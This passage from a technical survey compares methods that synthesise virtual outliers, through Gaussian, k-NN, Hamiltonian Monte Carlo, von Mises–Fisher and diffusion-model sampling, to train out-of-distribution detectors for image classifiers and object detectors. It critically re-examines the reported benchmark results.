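| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Six datasets | 27.4 / 94.5 | 22.5 / 95.3 |

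VOS detected out-of-distribution inputs better in every comparison, and performance on the original task barely changed. The mAP was 48.9 on PASCAL-VOC, compared with 48.7 for the ordinary detector, and 31.3 on BDD-100K, compared with 31.2. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet was 94.7%, compared with 94.8% without VOS.

VOS's lead over the best competing method was often smaller. On BDD-100K, CSI, which trains a network partly by having it recognise rotated images, had FPR95s of 47.1% and 37.1%. VOS's were 2.8 and 1.5 points lower, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7 across three runs. On CIFAR-10, a post-hoc detector based on correlations between features reached 27.3% with the WideResNet and 23.1% with the DenseNet.

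### Later tests

The advantage disappeared on larger images. When Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, VOS had an average FPR95 of 49.0%, slightly worse than the 48.1% of maximum softmax probability on a plain classifier. Both had an AUROC of 90.0%. Among the individual test sets, VOS lowered FPR95 from 47.6% to 39.4% on one set of scenes but raised it from 31.8% to 43.0% on photographs of plants. On CIFAR-100, with the same kind of network, VOS still helped, reducing FPR95 from 80.2% to 74.0%. The same group invented VOS, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the ImageNet-100 result.

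Karzanov and Detyniecki also found that the benefit depends on the data. When they trained on some dog breeds and tested on similar ones, VOS cut FPR95 from 80% to 5%. On photographs of industrial products, where the outliers were defective items, it raised FPR95 from 27.7% to 70.8%. On retinal images, it made almost no difference (80.0% compared with 81.5%). All three are near-OOD tasks, so the similarity of the outliers to the known classes does not by itself predict whether VOS will help.

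The object-detection results have held up better, although the original test had flaws. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found people or parts of people in 106 of the test's outlier images and dining tables in 142. Both are PASCAL-VOC classes, so the test could count a correct detection as a mistake. The test also left out images in which the detector found nothing, which made up 36% of the MS-COCO images with the ordinary PASCAL-VOC detector.

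Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones, and split the PASCAL-VOC tests into near-OOD objects, such as zebras and laptops, and far-OOD ones. VOS had a higher AUROC than the energy score on all four sets, by 2.9 to 6.8 points. On far objects from MS-COCO, its FPR95 was 44.9%, compared with 56.2% for the energy score. On near objects, the two methods had similar FPR95: 44.6% for VOS and 45.5% for the energy score on MS-COCO, and 60.0% and 57.9% on OpenImages.

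Newer post-hoc detectors sometimes matched or beat VOS on the same tests without training on outliers. One that uses only the plain detector's softmax probabilities reached 44.8% on the near objects from MS-COCO. Another, based on activations inside the network, had an FPR95 of 15.8% for driving scenes with MS-COCO outliers, compared with 49.1% for VOS, but it did poorly when PASCAL-VOC was the known data.

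### What the Gaussian model assumes

The method needs the features of each class to be roughly Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested this on large ImageNet classifiers while studying detection with the Mahalanobis distance, which is based on the same Gaussian model as VOS. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the lengths of the feature vectors should be nearly constant within a class, for the same reason that the distances in the calculation above vary so little. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied far more than that, and many features lay much farther from their class mean than they would under a Gaussian. However, one vision transformer, trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, fitted the model well.

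Such heavy tails matter for VOS because its virtual outliers lie so close to the class. If some genuine members are 20% or 30% farther from the class mean than a typical member, they lie beyond these outliers. VOS then trains the model to treat a point as unfamiliar even though it is closer to the mean than some of the class's own examples.

Sharing one covariance across all classes is a further simplification. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over directions. It was 0.26 for SwinV2, so a class's variance in a given direction typically differed from the shared value by about half. For the well-behaved transformer it was 0.05, or about 22%. In their own, smaller network, Karzanov and Detyniecki saw that some classes looked round and others elongated. With a shared covariance, virtual outliers land too far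 from classes that are tighter than average and can land among the real members of wider ones.

Sharing a covariance across classes is hard to avoid, though, because estimating one takes a lot of data. The object detectors use 1,024-dimensional features. A covariance computed from the 1,000 stored examples of one class would have zero variance in at least 25 directions, so it could not be inverted and the Gaussian would have no ordinary density. Pooling the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC provides 20,000 examples. Even then, pytorch-ood adds 0.0001 to every variance to keep the matrix invertible. Longer queues of stored examples generally helped in the original tests, although not with every increase in length. AUROC on the noisy images was 77.0% with 50 stored examples per class and 83.4% with 1,000.

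The worst published result for VOS is on Deformable DETR, a newer, transformer-based object detector. Du describes its features as highly irregular and a poor fit for Gaussians. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data and MS-COCO as the outliers, VOS had an FPR95 of 97.5% and an AUROC of 54.4%, close to guessing. The energy score may also contribute to the poor result, because the detector learns a separate yes-or-no decision for each class instead of using a softmax over all of them, which may make the score less suitable.

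*Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) calls the Gaussian model "a strong and restrictive assumption" and samples outliers without assuming any particular distribution. *VMF-GOS* (2026) scales every feature vector to the same length and replaces the Gaussian with another parametric model, a distribution over directions.

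## What if the features are not Gaussian?

Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS) makes virtual outliers without fitting a distribution to the features. It finds training examples in sparse regions by their k-NN distance, adds random noise to their features, and keeps the results that lie farthest from the data. It does not require a class to be round or to have the same shape as other classes, so it should work better on the irregular features that VOS handles poorly. *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis*, which introduced the method, also changed the loss that shapes the features, and the gains depend heavily on that change.

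### From isolated examples to outliers

Like VOS, NPOS stores recent features in a queue for each class. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Scale the stored feature vectors to length 1 and compute the k-NN distance of each.
2. In each class, pick the features with the largest distances.
3. Around each of these, draw several candidates by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction.
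4. Keep the candidate with the largest k-NN distance from the stored features, and discard the rest.
5. Train a small network φ to separate the kept vectors from the features of real images, and update the classifier along with it.

Suppose the queue holds five features in a plane, A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (0, 1), D (1, 1) and E (3, 1), and k is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example skips the scaling to length 1. The first four points are the corners of a square, and each has its second-nearest neighbour at a distance of 1. For E, that distance is 2.24, so NPOS starts from E. Three draws of noise might give these candidates:

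| Candidate | Distance to E | Distance to D | k-NN distance, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 0.9) | 0.61 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| (3.1, 1.6) | 0.61 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| (3.6, 0.9) | 0.61 | 2.60 | **2.60** |

NPOS keeps the last one, which is on the opposite side of E from the square. With k = 1, the three would tie, because E is the nearest neighbour of each.

The settings NPOS actually used are less selective than the example. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the queues held 600 features per class, k was 300, and NPOS started from the 200 most isolated features in each class, so a third of each class counted as its edge. If the classes are well separated, about half of a feature's class is closer to it than its 300th nearest neighbour. The distance to that neighbour therefore reflects how far the feature is from the bulk of its class more than how sparse its immediate surroundings are.

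In a 512-dimensional feature space, noise with σ² = 0.1, the value used in the CIFAR experiments, has a length of about 7.2, which varies by only about 0.2 between draws. All the candidates around an example are therefore about equally far from it, so the choice of σ matters more than the choice among candidates. On ImageNet-100, detection was stable for moderate values of σ² and got worse when σ² was very large, probably because the outliers became too easy to reject. The paper suggests instead that such outliers overlap with ID data. That could happen in a plane, but in hundreds of dimensions a long random step almost never lands in another class.

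The loss has the same two-class form as in VOS, but φ now receives the whole feature vector instead of the energy alone, so it can learn where the outliers lie. The term for real images moves their features towards the region that φ classifies as ID. At test time, the detector scores an image by its largest softmax probability and doesn't use φ, so the outliers can help only by changing the features during training.

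### The procedure as rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards the draws that fail a test. Let $\hat p$ be an estimate of the density of ID features and β a low level of density. NPOS aims for outliers from the part of $\hat p$ that lies at or below that level:

$$Q(v) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[\hat p(v) \le \beta]\;\hat p(v)}{Z}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and Z is the probability that $\hat p$ gives to the low-density region. One can sample from Q by picking a training feature at random, adding Gaussian noise, and keeping the result if its density is below β. The first two steps draw from a kernel density estimate, which is the average of small Gaussians centered on the training features.

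In the example above, we treat a k-NN distance greater than 1.5 as a density below β. A draw that starts from B and lands at (1.4, 0.3) has a distance of 0.81, so the test rejects it. Four of the five possible starting points are corners of the square, and most draws from them would also fail. Of the three candidates around E, the first fails and the other two pass.

NPOS avoids the wasted draws by starting only from isolated features and keeping only the farthest candidate. This shortcut no longer samples from Q, because it discards candidates that would have passed, such as (3.1, 1.6), and keeps one candidate even if all of them fall in a dense region. The formula explains the idea behind the method, but the outliers that the network trains on may not follow it.

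### The sampler and the features

The main experiments fine-tune CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions into one feature space. The loss used with NPOS gives each class j a prototype $\mu_j$, which here is CLIP's vector for the class name. The output for class j is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and $\mu_j$, and training applies cross-entropy to the softmax of these outputs. This turns each image's features towards the prototype of its class and away from the others, which makes the classes compact.

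To separate the effect of this loss from that of the sampler, the inventors also trained VOS with the compact loss and NPOS with ordinary cross-entropy. These are the average FPR95s on ImageNet-100 over four test sets, in per cent:

| Loss on ID images | Gaussian sampler (VOS) | k-NN sampler (NPOS) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| Compact classes | 15.1 | 5.8 |

Replacing the Gaussian sampler gained 1.3 points with ordinary cross-entropy and 9.3 points with compact classes. (The 19.2% may be slightly too low. The VOS row repeats numbers for two test sets, and the four printed values average 20.2%.) The gains probably differ because an isolated example in a class with no clear edge may lie among the members of another class, and noise around it then produces poor outliers. When the classes are compact, isolated examples are more likely to lie at a real edge.

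With ordinary cross-entropy, training on synthetic outliers gave an FPR95 of 17.9%, the same as applying a post-hoc detector, the k-NN distance, to the plain fine-tuned network. The outliers did help with the compact loss, since reducing the weight of the outlier term from 0.1 to 0.01 worsened detection towards the level of that loss alone.

*Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* emphasises a much larger improvement in FPR95, from 41.9% to 5.8%. The 41.9% comes from the maximum softmax probability after ordinary fine-tuning, which is a weak baseline because CLIP had an FPR95 of 24.7% before any fine-tuning.

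### Weaker networks and more classes

NPOS does much worse with networks that start from random weights. These figures are all for ImageNet-100:

| Network | Starting point | FPR95 with NPOS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP | 4.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50x4 | CLIP | 7.9 |
| ResNet-101 | Random weights | 31.1 |
| ResNet-34 | Random weights | 44.0 |

The architecture matters little among the CLIP models, since a ResNet comes close to the transformers. CLIP's earlier training on a vast number of captioned images distinguishes the top three rows from the others. These images probably included many plants, textures and scenes like those in the test sets, so CLIP's features may already have separated them from the known classes.

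The advantage over VOS also varies. With the ResNet-101, VOS had an FPR95 of 57.0%, 25.9 points worse than NPOS. About 16 of those points come from one test set, photographs of textures, where NPOS had 4.0% and VOS had 67.9%. With the ResNet-34, which Du and colleagues tested in their later comparison, NPOS was 5 points better than VOS. Training length complicates the comparison with post-hoc detectors, because NPOS was trained for 500 passes through the data and the plain networks behind those detectors were trained for 100.

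The results on CIFAR-100 are similarly uneven. With a ResNet-34, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 40.8%, compared with 68.2% for VOS. On house numbers, NPOS reduced the FPR95 from 76.6% to 18.0%, but on one set of scene photographs it did worse, with 80.4% compared with 30.0% for VOS.

On ImageNet-1K, again with CLIP, NPOS averaged 37.9%, compared with 42.2% for the k-NN distance on a plainly fine-tuned network. NPOS did better on plants (16.6% against 29.2%) and textures (46.1% against 64.4%) but worse on both sets of scenes (43.8% against 35.6%, and 45.3% against 39.6%). Their average AUROCs were almost equal, at 91.2% and 91.0%.

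### Exploring the space between classes

NPOS stays close to the examples it starts with, so its outliers may leave large areas uncovered. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) propose HamOS, which starts halfway between two classes and builds a Markov chain from there, a random sequence in which each new point depends only on the one before it.

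The chain moves on a sphere, because the network scales its features to length 1. Let $d_a(z)$ be the distance from a point z to its k-th nearest neighbour in class a, and $d_b(z)$ the same for class b. HamOS defines a potential energy

$$U(z) = -\log \frac{d_a(z)+d_b(z)}{2}$$

which is low where z is far from both classes. This is unrelated to the energy score. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, treats z as the position of a frictionless ball on a surface whose height is U. The ball also has a momentum q, and its total energy is $H = U(z) + \tfrac12\|q\|^2$. A chain for classes a and b proceeds as follows:

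1. Add the mean feature vectors of the two classes and scale the sum to length 1. This is the starting point.
2. Give the ball a random push along the surface of the sphere.
3. Simulate its motion in several small steps. Each step adjusts the momentum according to the slope of U and moves the ball along a great circle.
4. Accept the end point with probability $e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}}$, or with certainty if H has fallen. Reject it in any case if its estimated density under some known class is much higher than that of the starting point.
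5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the current position, and use the positions from all rounds as outliers.

Exact motion would leave H unchanged, so an accurate simulation rarely triggers the first kind of rejection. The second kind guards against mistaken OOD generation. HamOS runs such chains in parallel between each class and its nearest neighbours.

The chain is only weakly biased away from the classes. A very long chain would visit each point with a frequency proportional to its average distance from the two classes. On a sphere of radius 1, no distance exceeds 2, and a point at distance 1.4 would be only 40% more likely to be visited than one at distance 1.0. In many dimensions, almost the whole sphere is about 1.4 away from any given point, so a very long chain would mostly produce random directions. Li and Zhang want outliers at many different distances, and a short chain that starts between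 two classes supplies them, so the chain doesn't need to reach this long-run pattern.

HamOS adds a loss meant to make each outlier unlikely under every class. As printed, this loss is smallest when one class takes all the probability, the opposite of outlier exposure's target, so its sign is presumably a misprint. The ID images train with the loss of an earlier method, CIDER, which also makes classes compact but uses no outliers. At test time, the score is the k-NN distance. Li and Zhang started every method from an already trained ResNet and fine-tuned it for 20 passes through the data, with these average FPR95s:

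| Known data | VOS | NPOS | CIDER | HamOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.4 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.6 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | 46.0 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 44.6 |

Li and Zhang report gains of 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100, both relative reductions from the best competing method. In percentage points, HamOS improved on NPOS by 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and on CIDER by 3.0 on CIFAR-100. The standard deviations across runs on CIFAR-100 were 1.4 for HamOS and 1.8 for CIDER. On ImageNet-1K, the stated 2.98% gain over VOS is 1.4 points, and PALM, a compact loss that uses no outliers, came within 1.0 point of HamOS.

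Comparison with the CIDER column gives a rough measure of what the outliers add to a compact representation. HamOS was better than CIDER by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet-1K, although it also trains a separate classification layer that CIDER lacks. NPOS did worse than CIDER on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. These results suggest that much of NPOS's original advantage came from the compact loss, although twenty passes of fine-tuning may be too few for NPOS.

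### Leaving a class where it hardly varies

Karzanov and Detyniecki kept a simple description of each class but changed the direction in which they place outliers. Their method, geometrically constrained outlier synthesis (GCOS), finds the principal components of a class's features, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. It excludes the leading components that together explain at least 90% of the variance. It then creates an outlier by moving a distance α from the class mean along one of the remaining directions, where real examples hardly vary.

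GCOS uses held-out images of the same class to set the length of the step. It computes their Mahalanobis distances and takes the 95th and 99th percentiles. A binary search finds the two step lengths that put an outlier at these distances, and GCOS picks the step length α at random between them. Because the percentiles come from real images, GCOS needs no assumption about how quickly the density of a class falls off.

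An outlier's direction from the class mean matters more than its distance. If the 128 features in these experiments were Gaussian, the 95th percentile of the Mahalanobis distance would be about 12.5. An ordinary class member at that distance deviates slightly in all 128 directions, whereas a GCOS outlier lies 12.5 standard deviations from the mean in a single direction. Hardly any real example would be more than three or four standard deviations out in that direction, so a classifier can separate the outlier easily, even though some class members have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large. VOS outliers deviate a little in every direction, so they are not as easy to separate.

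The accompanying loss separates real examples from outliers by their energy, as in VOS, but with a margin that adapts to each batch (the signs in the printed formula are reversed). Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on their tasks with dogs, industrial products and retinal images, and on coloured digits, where they swapped the colours to make the outliers. GCOS had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 86.2% for VOS and 84.6% for training without outliers. On industrial products, where VOS had made detection much worse, GCOS lowered FPR95 from 27.7% to 23.1%. On retinal images, its FPR95 was still poor at 73.0%. The comparison does not include NPOS or HamOS.

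Two of the four tasks are weaker evidence than they look. In the dog test, VOS has an FPR95 of 5% and GCOS has 0%, but the difference is probably one image, because the results move in steps of five points, which suggests there are about 20 outliers. In the digit test, a three in a new colour is still a three, so it would count as ID under Zhang and colleagues' definition, and rejecting it would be a mistake.

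Karzanov and Detyniecki also tried turning the scores into p-values, which estimate how often an ID image would look at least as strange and would let a user choose the false alarm rate in advance. With the main version of GCOS, AUROC fell to 76.0% on coloured digits and 2.4% on dogs. They suggest that the dog dataset left too few held-out images per class. That could explain an AUROC near 50%, but 2.4% means that the unfamiliar breeds almost always scored as more familiar than the known ones, which suggests that the score was reversed.

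### Classes with few examples

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have most of the images and many classes have very few. In the long-tailed versions of CIFAR, the largest class usually has 100 times as many images as the smallest. A sampler that follows the overall density would produce few outliers around the rare classes, and a detector may confuse images from those classes with unfamiliar ones. *VMF-GOS* makes the same number of outliers for every class to address this.

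It describes a class by a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian for directions. The density at a unit vector z is proportional to $e^{\kappa \mu^\top z}$, where μ is the mean direction and κ measures how tightly the class gathers around it. In a space with d dimensions and for large κ, the quantity $\xi = 2\kappa(1-\mu^\top z)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is d − 1 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2(d-1)}$. VMF-GOS picks ξ at random between two and three standard deviations above the mean, and then picks a random direction in which to leave μ. With $t = 1 - \xi/2\kappa$ and a unit vector $v_\perp$ at right angles to μ, the outlier is

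$$v = t\mu + \sqrt{1-t^2}\;v_\perp$$

With d = 129 and κ = 500, the mean of ξ is 128 and its standard deviation is 16, so VMF-GOS picks values between 160 and 176. The outliers lie 33 to 35 degrees from the mean direction, while a typical class member lies about 29 degrees from it. As with VOS, the ring is barely outside the class. The formula replaces the search among 10,000 draws, but the outliers still depend on how well a parametric model fits. For a rare class, μ and κ are estimated from only a few images. The estimated mean direction is pulled towards those images, so the class may look tighter than it is and the ring may overlap with class members not in the training data.

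The network trains on these outliers with the VOS loss and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss treats the outliers as extra classes to avoid and penalises confusion with rare classes more heavily. *VMF-GOS* reports better detection on long-tailed CIFAR than methods that train on real outliers.

Two of VMF-GOS's inventors soon questioned whether long-tailed data needs such special training. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) trained a plain classifier whose only adjustment was a correction for class frequency. Its Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 46.5% on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Scaling the features to length 1 and sharing one covariance across classes raised this to 85.7%, and raised the AUROC on long-tailed CIFAR-100 from 50.4% to 78.4%. In several networks, rare classes had feature vectors 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as common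 ones, which distorts any distance that includes length. This distortion is a reason to sample on a sphere, as VMF-GOS does. However, the improved Mahalanobis score was hardly better than the energy score, which reached 85.1% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with the same classifier. The paper did not compare either score with VMF-GOS.

### Mixing features and shortening them

The simplest sampler in this group, *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), uses no density estimate. It averages the features of two images from different classes, with random weights λ and 1 − λ. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means become equally far from a common centre and equally spaced around it.

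A mixture of two classes must then lie closer to the centre than either class does. With C classes whose means are at distance m from the centre, mixing two of the means gives a point at distance

$$m\sqrt{1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{C}{C-1}}$$

For ten classes and λ = ½, this is 0.67m. BootOOD reinforces the difference by training the network to place mixed features closer to the centre than real ones. A small extra network learns to assign each mixture to one of several shells inside the usual radius, and a penalty discourages mixtures from pointing towards any class. Because the mixtures come from the current batch rather than a queue, these losses can adjust the whole network, unlike the outlier term in VOS. But the algorithm picks the target shell at random, regardless of the mixture, so the small network has no information to predict it from, and on average the loss can only pull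 mixtures towards a middle radius.

On near-OOD tests, BootOOD had an AUROC of 92.4% with CIFAR-10 as the known data, 83.1% with CIFAR-100, and 84.2% with a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.7% for the post-hoc k-NN distance, 87.3% for NPOS, and 94.1% for outlier exposure with real images.

Each of the three BootOOD results uses a different score: the length of the feature vector for CIFAR-10, the entropy of the softmax probabilities for CIFAR-100, and the maximum softmax probability for ImageNet. Wang and colleagues say they chose the scores using ID validation images, but one cannot tell from those images alone how well a score detects outliers. With the maximum softmax probability, the CIFAR-10 result falls to 89.2%, compared with 87.7% for a plain classifier using the same score. On CIFAR-100, feature length, which BootOOD is designed to control, had an AUROC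 of 43.1%, which is worse than guessing.

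## How does a diffusion model turn an embedding into an outlier image?

During training, a diffusion model receives images mixed with noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, ε is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. The model learns to predict ε from $x_t$. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step.

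A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion also takes a prompt, which CLIP's text encoder converts into vectors that guide every prediction. In the prompt "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish", one vector stands for "jellyfish". The model accepts any vector of the same size in its place, even one that matches no word. If the replacement lies just outside a known class, the resulting picture may be a useful outlier.

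### Dream-OOD

Du and colleagues introduced this approach with a method called Dream-OOD:

1. Train an image encoder on the known classes so that each image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, points towards the vector for its class name.
2. Add Gaussian noise to isolated features and keep the farthest candidates, as in NPOS.
3. Multiply each kept vector by the length of the class-name vector and put it in the prompt in place of the class name.
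4. Generate an image from the prompt with Stable Diffusion.
5. Train a classifier on the real and generated images with the VOS loss.

Step 1 is necessary because Stable Diffusion could not turn an ordinary classifier's features into meaningful images. The encoder is trained with the same kind of loss as NPOS, using the class-name vectors as fixed prototypes. The loss divides each class output by a constant τ, set to 0.1, before the softmax.

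Du and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class and trained a ResNet-34. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 38.8%. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations and was the best post-hoc detector in the comparison, had 41.2%. Accuracy on the known classes was almost unchanged. Du and colleagues highlight Dream-OOD's 19.8-point lead over NPOS, which they call the best baseline, on one set of scenes. But ReAct did much better than NPOS on those scenes, and Dream-OOD's lead over ReAct was 5.2 points.

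On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD's average FPR95 was 40.3%, compared with 46.7% for NPOS. Dream-OOD did better on all three sets of scenes, but NPOS did better on textures and far better on house numbers, where its FPR95 was 11.1% and Dream-OOD's was 58.8%.

### How much does the choice of vector matter?

Du and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing the vector, with the same number of images each time:

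| Vector used in the prompt | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 92.0 | 90.2 | 40.3 |
| Class name plus random noise | 89.9 | 88.8 | 45.3 |
| Class name plus learned noise | 91.5 | 87.7 | 48.1 |
| Halfway between two class names | 90.8 | 87.1 | 43.4 |

Random noise tended to produce either ordinary images of the class or images far from it. Learned noise, trained to push outliers away from the ID features, produced images that did not resemble the class. Interpolation mostly produced images that still belonged to a known class. Images made from the names of unrelated classes did worse than all three.

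Dream-OOD had the best results in every column, but on CIFAR-100 the choice of vector accounts for little of the improvement. The energy score of a plain classifier had an AUROC of 77.1%. Images made with random noise raised this to 88.8%, and Dream-OOD's more careful sampling added only 1.3 points. On ImageNet-100, random noise hardly helped, since the plain classifier already reached 89.5%. Learned noise came within 0.6 points of Dream-OOD there, although its images were far from the edge of a class.

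As the variance of the noise that Dream-OOD adds in step 2 rose from 0.02 to 0.2, its pictures of jellyfish and ladybirds gradually lost their resemblance to the class. A variance of 0.03 worked best, and 0.2 gave images too far from the known classes to be useful.

These values may be standard deviations rather than variances. The vectors have 768 dimensions, so noise with a variance of 0.03 would have a length of about 4.8, nearly five times the length of the original feature, and adding it would produce a vector pointing in an almost random direction. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the noise would have a length of about 0.8. Du and colleagues also used the value 0.01 to make extra training images for the known classes, which raised accuracy from 87.3% to 88.5%. That gain would be surprising if 0.01 were a variance, because the noise would then be almost three times as long as the feature.

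Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Dream-OOD's outliers are still too far from the known classes. Dream-OOD generates images from random noise and uses no pixels from the training images, so backgrounds and body shapes can change along with the object. They found that Dream-OOD's detection performance dropped sharply on near-OOD images.

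A vector can also be isolated because it has drifted away from anything meaningful, or towards another class. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, therefore add a second condition. Their method scores a candidate v by

$$-s \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(v,z_i)/s}$$

where the $z_i$ are the features of the n training images, d is a distance, and s sets how quickly an image's influence fades. A high score means that few training images lie near v. The method keeps v only if its score is high enough and the cosine of its angle to the class-name vector is also above a set minimum. With squared Euclidean distance, the score ranks candidates in the same order as a kernel density estimate, so in that case the second condition is the main change from Dream-OOD's sampling.

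### Crossing a decision boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keep Dream-OOD's encoder and generator but choose the vectors differently. They treat the encoder as a classifier that picks the class name closest in direction to an image's feature z. BOOD then changes z in small steps that raise the classification loss:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

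BOOD measures a feature's distance to the decision boundary by the number of steps before its predicted class changes. It selects the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, pushes them across the boundary, continues for two more steps, and decodes the results.

Suppose two class names have the vectors A (1, 0) and B (0, 1), and α is 0.05. A feature of class A at (0.78, 0.63) moves to (0.73, 0.68) and then to (0.68, 0.73), where the prediction changes to B. A feature at (0.95, 0.31) would need seven steps, so BOOD selects the first feature, which is closer to the boundary, and moves it two more steps to (0.58, 0.83).

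The example also shows a weakness of BOOD, which crosses a boundary between two known classes rather than one between known and unknown classes. The final point is closer to B than to A, and if class B is broad enough, the image may show a B. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many extra steps can push a feature into the ID region, and they found that two extra steps worked best. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, there is more room between classes than in this example.

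On CIFAR-100, BOOD averaged an FPR95 of 10.7% and an AUROC of 97.4%, compared with Dream-OOD's 40.3% and 90.2%. Liao and colleagues also tested the parts separately. Decoding the selected features without pushing them across the boundary gave an FPR95 of 99.6% and an AUROC of 7.8%, because the classifier learned to reject images of its own classes. Pushing randomly chosen features across the boundary gave an FPR95 of 44.3%, so the choice of features matters a great deal.

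The direction of the push matters less. When Liao and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian noise, FPR95 was 19.0%. Dream-OOD also adds Gaussian noise to features, but its FPR95 is 40.3%, so something other than the boundary crossing seems to account for about 21 of the 30 points between Dream-OOD and BOOD. BOOD's selection of features may explain part of this. Other differences in training could also contribute, since the 40.3% is Du and colleagues' original number and the two encoders used different values of τ.

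### Using the diffusion model's own embeddings

Dream-OOD and BOOD both assume that a vector at the edge of a class in the encoder's space produces an image at the edge of that class. In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) point out that nothing in the training ensures this. Their method, NCIS, obtains the vectors from the diffusion model itself. For each training image, it starts with the class-name vector and adjusts it by gradient descent so that Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in that image more accurately. It stops after three updates, which keeps the result close to the class-name vector.

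NCIS then describes each class with an invertible network that preserves volume. The network learns to make some of its outputs nearly zero for every member of the class, while the others remain free to vary. For example, if the members of a class are points (x, x²) on a curve, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, an ordinary Gaussian would be centred on (0, 1/3), where the class has no members. The transformation (x, y) → (x, y − x²) gives every member a second coordinate of zero, but leaves the centre's at 1/3, which identifies it as an outlier. Preserving volume prevents the network from shrinking everything to zero, and means that densities need no correction when NCIS moves between the network's input and output spaces.

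In the transformed space, NCIS fits a Gaussian to each class, draws unlikely points, and maps them back to vectors used in the prompt. A constant added to the variances controls how far the outliers are from their class. Smaller values generally improved detection, until the outliers became too similar to the training data. The generated images include a leopard-print boot for the class "leopard" and a green clay hamster.

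NCIS had an average FPR95 of 10.8% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as BOOD.

### Resizing and the CIFAR-100 results

Doorenbos and colleagues also found that much of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from how they shrank the images. Stable Diffusion usually makes images 512 pixels wide, and CIFAR's are 32 pixels wide. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and discards those in between, whereas bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Doorenbos and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, training with 6,400 outliers:

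| Resizing | Sampling | Embeddings | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 48.8 |
| Bilinear | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 33.5 |
| Bilinear | Gaussian for each class | Dream-OOD | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | Gaussian for each class | NCIS | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | Non-linear model | NCIS | 18.6 |
| Random choice of the two | Non-linear model | NCIS | 12.8 |

The two changes in resizing account for 21.1 of the 36 points gained. The new embeddings account for 9.3, and the non-linear model, which gives the method its name, for only 1.6. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on what the image shows. If the generated images carry traces of one kind of resizing, a classifier can learn to reject images with those traces, and its performance then depends on how the test images were processed. NCIS still did clearly better than Dream-OOD's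 embeddings when both used bilinear resizing.

The results for individual test sets, in FPR95, fit this explanation:

| Method | House numbers | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPOS | 11.1 | 79.1 | 56.3 | 51.7 | 35.2 | 46.7 |
| Dream-OOD | 58.8 | 70.9 | 24.3 | 1.1 | 46.6 | 40.3 |
| BOOD | 5.4 | 40.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| NCIS | 14.4 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

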